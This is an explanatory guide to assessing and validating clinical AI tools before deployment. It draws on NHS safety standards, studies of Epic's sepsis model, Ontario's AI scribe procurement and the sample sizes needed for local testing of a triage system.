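The argument explains why the evidence supports each claim. For the second claim, the hospital might argue that the test letters came from the same family doctors as its live letters, and that clinicians read them at their normal speed. If the test letters came from a hospital in another region, the results could be accurate and still not support the claim. Feakins and his co-authors criticise one proposed safety case for an AI system because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without such an argument.

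Safety cases can also become ceremonial, written to confirm a decision that someone has already made. Engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a team whose job is to argue that a system is safe may not look very hard for signs that it isn't. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired.

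A hospital that buys a finished product can't begin its safety case at the start of development, but it can begin before signing the contract, when a bad finding can still change what it buys. It can also ask someone outside the project to write the strongest argument against launching.

### What DCB0160 requires

In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 makes organisations responsible for assessing the clinical risks of the health IT systems they deploy. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. A manufacturer can give the same safety case to all its customers, but each organisation has to do its own DCB0160 assessment, because the risks also depend on its patients, staff and other software. Under NHS guidance, organisations should not adopt a technology that does not meet the standards.

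An organisation's work under DCB0160 has three main parts:

1. It appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety who leads the assessment.
2. It keeps a hazard log, a running list of the ways in which the system could harm patients, with the causes, the controls and the remaining risk for each.
3. It writes a safety case report, which summarises the argument and the evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

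One entry in the invented hospital's hazard log would be "a patient who needs urgent care joins the routine waiting list". Possible causes include a misread word in a scan, a missing flag, and a clinician who marks an urgent letter as routine. Each cause needs its own control, because reading more unflagged letters would not catch a clinician's mistake on a flagged one. The hospital would then rate how likely the harm still is with those controls in place, and how severe it could be.

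The people who draw up the log affect what it contains. At University College London Hospitals, a team preparing to use MiADE, an AI tool that uses clinicians' notes to suggest entries for patients' records, held workshops with clinicians, health informaticians and software engineers. According to *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system*, the risks fell into three groups: software failures, unexpected effects on the records system, and clinicians failing to check the suggestions properly. A group of only engineers might have concentrated on crashes and data leaks.

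Evidence for the report can come from a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how one NHS team used the results of a silent trial of chest X-ray software to prepare its DCB0160 safety case.

The clinical safety officer should not also be the accountable owner, because the officer may have to tell the owner that the system isn't ready. Under the standards, overall accountability for a system stays with the organisation's top management.

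The current version of DCB0160 dates from 2018, and its entry in the official register, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), still listed it as active in July 2026. Organisations must "have regard to" the standard, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. People often call it mandatory, which overstates its present legal force. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply with such standards, and the revised versions will probably use it.

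NHS England says the current standards do not adequately address AI. In 11 focus groups it held in 2025, participants consistently said the arrangements for enforcing compliance were insufficient. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response with its proposals for revision. Hospitals should follow the 2018 standard until a new version replaces it, and add whatever their AI systems need, such as a list of changes that void approval.

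### How many NHS tools have a safety case

No central body tracks compliance with the two standards, so Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. The 178 organisations that reported how many digital tools they used had 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product used by ten organisations as ten deployments. These figures cover all digital health tools, not only AI.

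Among deployments with usable data, 17.3% had safety documents under both standards, and 70.1% had none under either. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both. Cockburn mistakenly gives this figure as the share of all deployed tools. The overall share is lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with many tools tended to have lower compliance rates. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 tools, so an organisation can comply for a fairly large number of systems.

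The true gap may be wider. Three hospital trusts reported using only three digital tools each, which is hard to believe of a modern hospital, and one organisation counted only its five core patient record systems. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases, and they note that some organisations barely adapt a template or copy another organisation's case. Two of the authors sell clinical safety services and would gain if hospitals did more of this work, but the figures came from the organisations themselves.

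A tool without a safety case may still be safe. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. In one case, errors in software that calculated patients' risk of heart disease went undiscovered or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A safety case might not have revealed those errors, but an organisation without one has no record of having looked for them.

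### Telling people about the conditions

Few people will read the full statement, so the hospital has to give each group the part it needs.

Staff need to know when they must not rely on the system, and what to do instead. A card beside the screen could list the letters they should give to a clinician: handwritten letters, letters about children and incomplete letters. It should also include a warning that an unflagged letter may still be urgent. If a patient or family doctor phones to say the patient is getting worse, the clerk should ask a clinician to read the letter, whatever its label.

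Patients need instructions that they can follow without understanding the system. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a planned trial of an AI health education tool for people who have had a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. The researchers tell patients with symptoms such as chest pain, severe shortness of breath or fainting not to rely on the tool's answers, and instead to contact their doctor, go to the nearest emergency department or call the emergency number. The tool can't yet alert the clinical team automatically, so patients' safety depends partly on remembering these instructions.

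The hospital could tell patients on the routine list that software helped sort their referral letters and that it sometimes misses urgent ones, and give them a number to call if their symptoms worsen. But many patients won't know whether their symptoms are urgent, so the hospital should also tell the family doctor that the referral is on the routine list. The doctor wrote the letter and may be the only person outside the hospital who can recognise a mistake.

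A supervisor, such as a regulator, an inspector or the hospital's own board, needs the full statement, the evidence for the reliability target and a record of any exceptions. The hospital should keep every dated version of the statement, because questions may come years later, for example about a patient who died while an earlier version applied. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) says inquests may examine whether the AI output was advisory or determinative, what human oversight the hospital expected and whether it had trained its staff. The hospital may also have to identify which version of the product was running at the time.

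Institutions should check whether frontline users know the conditions by asking ten of them, including night and temporary staff, to answer from memory, "When must you not rely on this system?" *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, recommends that nurses check a tool's purpose, appropriate uses and approval status before using it. One measure it suggests is the share of AI-assisted documents with a completed safety checklist, but staff can complete a checklist without thinking about it, so questioning them is a better test.

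The person asking can then show them three sample letters, including one about a child and one with a missing page, and ask what they would do with each. If one clerk gets them wrong, the hospital can explain the conditions again. If six of the ten get them wrong, the card is probably unclear or the list too long, and the owner should rewrite it before the system goes live.

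## Checking what a vendor's assurances cover

Once the invented hospital has written its deployment conditions, it can compare them with the documents its vendor supplies. Vendors usually offer some mix of a security audit report, a management-system certificate, a model card, benchmark results, a regulatory clearance and a completed questionnaire. Even if all of these are accurate, the hospital may still not know how many of its urgent letters the system will miss.

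### Six common documents

Whoever reads a vendor's document should find out who examined the product, what they looked at and which version they had. The reader can then list what the hospital still doesn't know about its own use of the product.

| Document | What someone examined | Who examined it | Which version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit report (SOC 2 Type 2) | Whether the vendor's controls over data and systems worked during a set period | An accounting firm the vendor hired | The service as it ran in that period, which may have ended months ago | Whether the output is correct |
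| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages its AI work | A certification body the vendor pays | None, because the certificate covers an organisation or part of one | How well any particular product works |
| Model card | The model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits | Usually the vendor | The version on the card, if it names one | Whether the hospital's cases resemble the test cases |
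| Benchmark results | Performance on a fixed set of cases | The vendor or outside researchers | Sometimes an older version, or one with different settings | Whether the score reflects the errors that matter to the hospital |
| Regulatory clearance | Evidence that the product is acceptable for a stated purpose | A regulator, a body it approves or, for some low-risk devices, the manufacturer | The version submitted, plus any changes the regulator allows | Other uses, and results with the hospital's own staff |
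| Completed questionnaire | Often nothing | The vendor's own staff write the answers | Whichever version they had in mind | Whether the answers are true |

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the vendor's controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. Two lists in the report deserve a close reading. The first gives the exceptions, which are cases where the auditor found that a control had failed. The second gives what the auditor assumed customers would do themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. If the hospital leaves those accounts open, it can't rely on the auditor's conclusion about who can access its letters.

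ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes as the connected policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. A certification body audits an organization's system in two stages and then checks it periodically, according to *ISO 42001 explained* by DQS, which sells these audits.

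IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the vendor decides which parts of its business the management system covers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* adds that this can be a single department. A vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate for its research group while a different team builds the product the hospital is buying, so the hospital should ask for the certificate's scope statement. It can also ask whether the certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that issue these certificates (summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). BSI, a certification body, cautions that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. The certificate is still some evidence that the vendor keeps track of its models, and a vendor that does so is probably more likely to notice when an update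 makes one worse.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A good card can save the hospital a lot of work. If it states that the developers trained the model only on letters about adults, the hospital knows to exclude children without testing. But the vendor usually writes the card, and often nobody outside the company checks it.

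Benchmark scores can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. The hospital's system classifies 460 of its 500 daily letters correctly, a score of 92%. A program that never flagged anything would score 95%, because 475 of the letters aren't urgent, but it would miss all 25 urgent patients. The hospital should therefore ask how many urgent letters the system missed, how many letters it flagged wrongly, and what kinds of cases the test included. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the vendor's test report for a facial recognition service used a sample that was too small and did not represent the province's population. Some groups may therefore have more trouble proving their identity online than the vendor's report suggests.

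Regulatory clearance can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the type. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In Britain, manufacturers of most Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, declare their own devices compliant and then register them. The Ontario auditor approvingly cited NHS England's 2025 guidance that NHS organisations should use only AI scribes registered as Class I devices. Registration identifies a manufacturer who is legally responsible for the device, but it doesn't mean the regulator has compared a scribe's notes with what patients said.

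The questionnaire is the weakest of the six documents unless the vendor attaches proof. Asking for the vendor's most recent bias test, with its date and the number of people in each group, is more useful than asking "Do you test for bias?", because a vendor that hasn't done the work can easily answer yes but will find it harder to produce the test.

### The sepsis model that hospitals trusted

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get treatment early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems. The company also sold hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of them adopted it before outside researchers had published an evaluation.

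*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a retrospective study of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

Michigan researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis prediction model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's internal documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*, but the researchers measured 0.63.

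An AUC doesn't show how many patients a hospital will miss, because that also depends on the score at which the software raises an alert. Michigan used a threshold within the range Epic suggested, and the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients (6,971). About one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis, and clinicians were already treating many of these patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find each one.

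In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why their figures differed from Epic's. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, though billing practices differ between hospitals, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions. Epic criticised the findings, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

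Michigan is one health system, so its result could have been unusual. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, made to find out why the model's performance varied among them. Because it varied, no single performance figure from a vendor or from Michigan could have been right for all nine.

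A second Michigan study of 77,000 adults, the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the same model's accuracy at the same hospital depended on which predictions the researchers counted. When they counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect an infection. The model seems to have been picking up the doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

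The invented hospital's vendor could make the same mistake without meaning to. It might test its system on archived letters, some of which a clerk had marked "URGENT" by hand when a clinician read them. The system would then score well by finding that word, which no letter has when it first arrives. The hospital should ask the vendor what information the system had in the test, and whether staff would have it when they need the output.

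### What changed in the second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic trained the new model on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

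Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was a fair guide this time.

The AUC still left out much of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded up to 30% of the sepsis cases at a site, and the AUC doesn't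 cover them.

Two other evaluations show how much the result depends on the method. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston, and scored it against three official definitions of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without local tuning at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine. The model raised about six false alerts for every true one when they judged it by each patient's highest score, and 24 when they judged the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician sees. They acknowledge that the hourly result depends on choices such as how far ahead the model has to predict.

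| Source of the figure | Version | What counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's documentation | First | Sepsis from billing codes, starting when a clinician intervened | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong and colleagues (2021) | First | Predictions from before sepsis began | 0.63 |
| University of Michigan (2024) | First | Whole stay; before sepsis criteria; before a blood culture order | 0.87; 0.62; 0.53 |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Second, tuned locally | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
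| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | Three definitions of sepsis, same patients | 0.85; 0.89; 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not tuned | Highest score per patient; every hour | 0.86; 0.62 |

A hospital also has to know which version it runs. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Managers still using the first version could have read the favourable 2026 results for the second as evidence about their own model. Critics can make the opposite mistake by citing the 2021 study, which tested the first version, against the second.

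### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, set up a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and other health professionals could buy. Vendors first declared that their products met requirements such as security controls. The agency then scored the vendors out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to be approved. The province's Auditor General published the scoring in May 2026.

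| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security, including audit reports and risk assessments | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
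| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A vendor that scored no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371. A vendor could have scored zero on all three of accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed, because no criterion had its own minimum score.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario disagreed and said the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. Its case is reasonable on security and privacy, which together made up 42% of the points. It is much weaker on accuracy, because a vendor could earn more than twice as many points for accepting the contract unchanged as for writing correct notes.

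The accuracy test used two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Medical professionals then compared each vendor's notes with the recordings. They found errors in the notes of all 20 vendors that went on to be approved:

- 9 systems invented information, such as a statement that there were "no masses found"
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed
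- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and 6 of these did so in both

The vendors had produced these notes on their own premises and signed a statement that nobody had edited them, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any product makes mistakes, but they were enough to show that a doctor couldn't safely sign the notes without reading them.

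Will Falk, a consultant who wrote a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, defended the programme in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He argued that the auditor had judged scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes. Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, pointed out that the errors occurred in testing, not in use with doctors. About 5,000 Ontario doctors were using the scribes.

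Falk is probably right that the products have improved, but then the 2024 test results no longer reflect what doctors are buying. The agency also cannot assume that doctors review the notes. The auditor found that OntarioMD, which had advised on the procurement, told doctors to review them, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had. Crawford's point would reassure patients more if someone had measured the errors in real appointments.

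A group of doctors who use AI scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026) that the coverage had missed the main problem, which was the agency's reliance on vendors' own reports without independent verification. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 had submitted no outside security report or certificate, and 5 had submitted no threat or privacy assessment. The rules allowed vendors to give a date to supply such documents later, and all 20 declared that they had them. When a vendor did submit a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted exceptions, but not whether it covered AI risks. They also took the vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada.

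Supply Ontario has since agreed to set minimum scores for technical criteria and to require bias test results in future AI purchases. Its current scribe contracts now require a yearly SOC 2 report. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations.

### Contract terms that give the hospital control

A vendor's documents describe what has already happened. The hospital can use the contract to gain some power over what happens after the purchase if it asks for specific terms before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

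| Term | What to require | What the hospital can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Written notice a fixed number of days ahead, with the new version number and the vendor's test results | Test the new version, or return to reading every letter |
| Right to test | Permission to run its own cases on each version and to share the results | Check the vendor's figures and compare notes with other hospitals |
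| Access to logs | Every output with its time and version number, in a form staff can search | Find out what happened to one patient's letter |
| Incident notice | Prompt warning of any serious fault, including faults found at other customers | Look for the same fault before it harms anyone |
| Exit and data return | Return of the data in a usable format, deletion of copies, and service for a set period after notice | Leave without losing records or stopping work |
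| Liability | Payment for harm caused by failures within the vendor's control, up to a sum that matches the possible damage | Recover some of the cost |

Vague wording can make these terms useless. A clause such as "The vendor will notify customers of material changes" lets the vendor decide what is material. The hospital could instead require notice of any change that alters the flag on even one letter in a fixed test set. The contract also needs to state explicitly that the hospital may share results, because some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results.

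Liability is often the hardest term to negotiate. Vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year of contract fees, which may be far less than the cost of one serious injury. A vendor can fairly refuse to pay for mistakes by the hospital's staff or for uses it warned against, but it has less reason to refuse when the harm came from a change it made to the model without notice.

If nobody at the hospital reads the change notices or downloads the logs, the contract becomes another ceremonial control. The accountable owner should name the person responsible for each task.

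### What a small institution can do

A clinic with three doctors can't make a large software company rewrite its contract, so it may have to accept the standard terms or go without the product. It still has some ways to reduce the risk.

A clinic can buy through a larger group. Supply Ontario took points away from vendors that asked for changes to its contract, and the approved vendors earned 47 of the 53 points on average. No clinic could have got such terms alone. But members of the group also inherit its mistakes. A clinic that buys from an approved list should ask for the evaluators' comments on the product it is considering, because a product could be approved in Ontario even if it recorded the wrong drug. Model clauses also help. In 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems.

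Small institutions can share testing as well. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study used the same method, but each analysed its own records and no patient data moved between them. Ten clinics could test a scribe in a similar way by agreeing on a set of acted conversations and dividing up the notes to check. Each clinic would still need to check a few of its own cases, since the sepsis results differed so much between sites, but it wouldn't have to design the test.

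The last option is a narrower use, in which an undetected error does less harm. Suppose the invented hospital's vendor refuses to give notice of model changes. The hospital could use the system only to choose the order in which clinicians read the letters, and still have them read all 500. If an unannounced update made the system worse, an urgent letter might wait until the afternoon, but a clinician would still read it. The hospital would lose most of the time it hoped to save, and it may decide before signing that the product is no longer worth the price.

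### Evidence that vendors should produce once

Vendors can fairly complain that their customers duplicate each other's checks. A company with 400 hospital customers may receive 400 questionnaires that ask about the same servers in slightly different words. Its engineers then spend time answering them instead of working on the product, and the customers eventually pay for that time. If every customer also sent its own security testers, the testing would create new risks for everyone's data. Small vendors suffer most because they have fewer people to respond. A working group of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian policy research organisation, makes a related argument. Its *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI's Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada's Commercialization Opportunity* (2026) warns that fragmented procurement and regulation could keep Canada from building on its early adoption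 of AI scribes.

Vendors are right that customers can share some evidence. The security of shared servers, the origin of the training data and a comparison between the old and new versions are the same for every customer, so one competent examiner can check them for all. SOC 2 reports exist for this purpose. Customers should accept such evidence if the examiner is independent, the report names the version they will use, and they can read the whole report, including the exceptions.

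Evidence gathered centrally can't cover what differs between customers. Epic's own accuracy range for its second sepsis model held up well, but a hospital could not have learned from any central test whether to set its alert threshold at 14 or 37. A central mistake also spreads further than a local one, as the number of Ontario doctors using the approved scribes shows. The hypothetical hospital would do well to accept its vendor's security audit, skip its own 200-question form, and use the time saved for clinicians to test the system on the hospital's letters.

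## Testing the system on the institution's own cases

Local validation means testing a system on the deployer's own cases, with its own staff and equipment, before relying on it. Only a test on the example hospital's own letters can show how many urgent ones the system would miss there. The hospital can validate the system in three stages, starting with the one that puts no patient at risk.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
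|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Staff run old letters through the system and compare its flags with clinicians' judgments | Missed letters and false alarms, for each kind of letter | Faults in the live connection, recent changes in the letters, and how clinicians react to flags |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live letters, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output | The daily number of flags, technical failures, and errors on today's letters | How clinicians react to flags |
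| Limited live use | Clinicians rely on the system for a small share of letters | How people use the flags, how much time they save, and what shortcuts they take | Rare errors, and any missed letter that nobody reads |

During the first two stages, clinicians still read all 500 letters a day, so a bad system wastes some staff time but doesn't delay anyone's treatment. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres, puts a decision after each of these stages. A system that fails on past cases doesn't enter a silent trial, and one that fails the silent trial doesn't go live.

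Past letters take little effort to use, and staff can rerun the same set whenever the vendor changes the model. They should draw the letters at random from a recent period and keep the crooked scans and rambling letters, because those may be the ones the system gets wrong. The hospital also shouldn't give the vendor the correct answers. If the vendor tunes the system on some of the hospital's letters, staff have to test it on others.

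A silent trial can expose problems that don't appear in archived cases. For example, the archive may hold complete letters, while in live use the second page sometimes arrives an hour after the first. The trial also provides independent answers to check the system against with little extra work, because clinicians are reading every letter anyway and can't see the flags. In four weeks they would find about 700 urgent letters. A system that misses 8% of them would miss about 56, enough for the hospital to estimate the true miss rate at roughly 6% to 10%.

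Neither stage shows what clinicians do once they can see the flags. Limited live use does, but it produces evidence slowly. If the hospital starts by using the system on a tenth of its letters, two or three of those will be urgent each day, and collecting 59 urgent letters will take about 24 days. The hospital will learn which urgent letters the system missed only if someone keeps reading the unflagged ones throughout.

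### Who decides the right answer

To count the system's errors, the hospital needs to know which letters were urgent. The two senior clinicians who judge the letters without seeing the flags should work from a written definition of "urgent" and use only what each letter contained when it arrived. A third can settle their disagreements. The hospital should record how often the two disagree, because this limits how precisely any test can measure the system's errors. If they disagree about one urgent letter in ten, a test can't establish that the system catches 96% of urgent letters.

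Using later events in place of judgment can mislead. If a clinician spotted a dangerous symptom in a letter and the patient was treated within two days, the patient may have recovered fully, so the letter may look routine in hindsight.

The hospital's old records contain a clinician's decision on every letter, and scoring the system against those decisions would save many hours of reading. But the clinicians sometimes missed urgent letters too. In those cases, the hospital would count a correct flag as a false alarm and a repeat of the clinician's mistake as a success.

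A common fix is to have an expert reread only the letters on which the system and the old record disagree. This can raise the system's score but never lower it, because the expert may find that the system was right on some of these letters but won't see the letters that both got wrong in the same way. The expert should also reread a random sample of the letters on which they agree.

Records become much less useful for testing once the system is live, because the system has helped to create them. Each day, the system flags 23 urgent letters, which clinicians then mark as urgent, and misses two, which go into the booking records as "routine". If an analyst compares the flags with those records, the system will appear to have caught 23 of 23 urgent letters. It would still score 100% if it missed ten a day. Epic's first sepsis model had a related problem, because its developers used billing codes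 and clinicians' actions to determine which patients had sepsis.

If the vendor also trains the next version on the same records, the new model will learn that letters like the two missed ones are routine.

The hospital can avoid this by testing on letters from the silent trial or from before the system influenced any decision. After launch, it has to draw a fresh random sample that includes unflagged letters, remove the labels, and have clinicians judge the letters again.

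### How many letters the hospital has to read

Suppose the hospital wants to be confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of urgent letters. A system that misses exactly 5% has a 95% chance of catching any one urgent letter, so its chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A system with a higher miss rate would have an even smaller chance. If the hospital's system catches all 59 urgent letters in a test, the hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

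One letter in 20 is urgent, so clinicians have to read about 1,180 letters to find 59 urgent ones. At three minutes each, this takes 59 hours, or one hour for each urgent letter. If two clinicians read every letter independently, it would take 118 hours in total. A random batch of 1,180 letters might contain 50 or 70 urgent ones, so the readers should continue until they have found 59.

Even with two readers, the test takes less time than the hospital hopes to save in a week. Reading all 500 letters takes its clinicians 25 hours a day, and the system would save them up to 22 of those hours because they would not have to read 439 of the letters.

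The hospital's system catches 92% of urgent letters, so its chance of catching all 59 and passing the test is 0.92 to the power 59, or about 0.7%. On average, it would miss four or five. The test would correctly stop the hospital from relying on the flags alone.

Many good systems will also fail the test. One that catches 99% of urgent letters has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. The hospital can fail fewer good systems by reading more letters and allowing a miss or two. Each row in the table gives the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

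| Misses allowed | Urgent letters needed | Letters to read | Hours for one reader | Chance that a 99% system passes | Chance that a 92% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 59 | 55% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 93 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 124 | 87% | 0.2% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it could start with the first row and switch to the second after finding one miss, reading on to 93 letters, a system with a 5% miss rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of about 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance.

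The hospital's conditions are slightly stricter than this example, because they allow at most one urgent letter in 25, or 4%, to stay in the routine pile. To show that the miss rate is below 4%, the test needs 74 urgent letters without a miss, which means 74 hours of reading. The conditions cover the clinicians as well as the system, so the test should include every step of the planned work. Clinicians should judge the flagged letters and read whatever share of the unflagged ones the owner proposes.

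All these figures assume that the letters are independent. If 40 of the 59 urgent letters come from one large family practice that uses a clear template, the test mostly shows that the system can read that template.

### Groups of patients and rare, severe errors

A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for some patients. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared the errors that several models made for Black and White patients in Maryland and Florida when predicting who would soon return to hospital. Even with the same model, the racial gap in errors varied between hospitals within each state. A vendor may therefore report equal error rates for both groups nationally when the rates differ at a particular hospital.

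The invented hospital would have trouble finding such a gap with its basic test. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, only about six of the 59 urgent letters will concern these patients. Even if the system catches all six, its true miss rate for the group could be as high as 39%. The hospital would need 59 urgent letters from this group alone. To find them, it would have to read about 11,800 letters in a random sample, or about 1,180 if it selected only letters about these patients. The four-week silent trial would also supply about 70 urgent letters from the group.

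The hospital can't test every group separately, and if it compares 20 of them, one may look worse by chance. It should choose a few in advance where it has reason to expect the system to do worse. Letters from a practice with old scanning equipment, or to a clinic that treats an unusual disease, may be harder for the system than letters about older patients, so the groups need not be demographic.

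Rare errors are harder still to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an error affects fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000, the hospital would need to test about 3,000 urgent letters and find no such error. At 25 urgent letters a day, collecting that many would take four months. A miss rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, since a patient who waits a week too long counts the same as one who dies.

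To test for the worst errors, clinicians can write letters designed to trigger them. One letter might mention the alarming symptom only on the last page. Another might describe two members of the same family, one of whom is seriously ill. If the system fails on such a letter, the hospital knows the error is possible and can add a control or exclude similar letters. The letters are invented, so the result doesn't show how often the error will occur.

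### Choosing how much people should review

To meet its reliability target, the hospital still needs a faster way to find missed letters than reading a random half of the unflagged letters. Clinicians could read far fewer if the system also scored each letter and the missed ones tended to score just below the threshold for a flag.

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a method for choosing such a threshold and checking that it works. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services for AI, published it in September 2026. In the simplest version, an AI agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. Cases at or above a chosen level of confidence go through without review, and the rest go to a person. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is:

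R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here *c* is the share of cases that go through without review, *a* is the share of unreviewed cases that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If 60% of cases go through without review and 80% of those are right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, R is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 84%.

The average cost of a case is:

C = cost of running the agent + (1 − c) × cost of one review

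The institution sets a target for R and looks for the threshold that meets it at the lowest cost. If every review costs the same, this is the threshold that sends the fewest cases to people.

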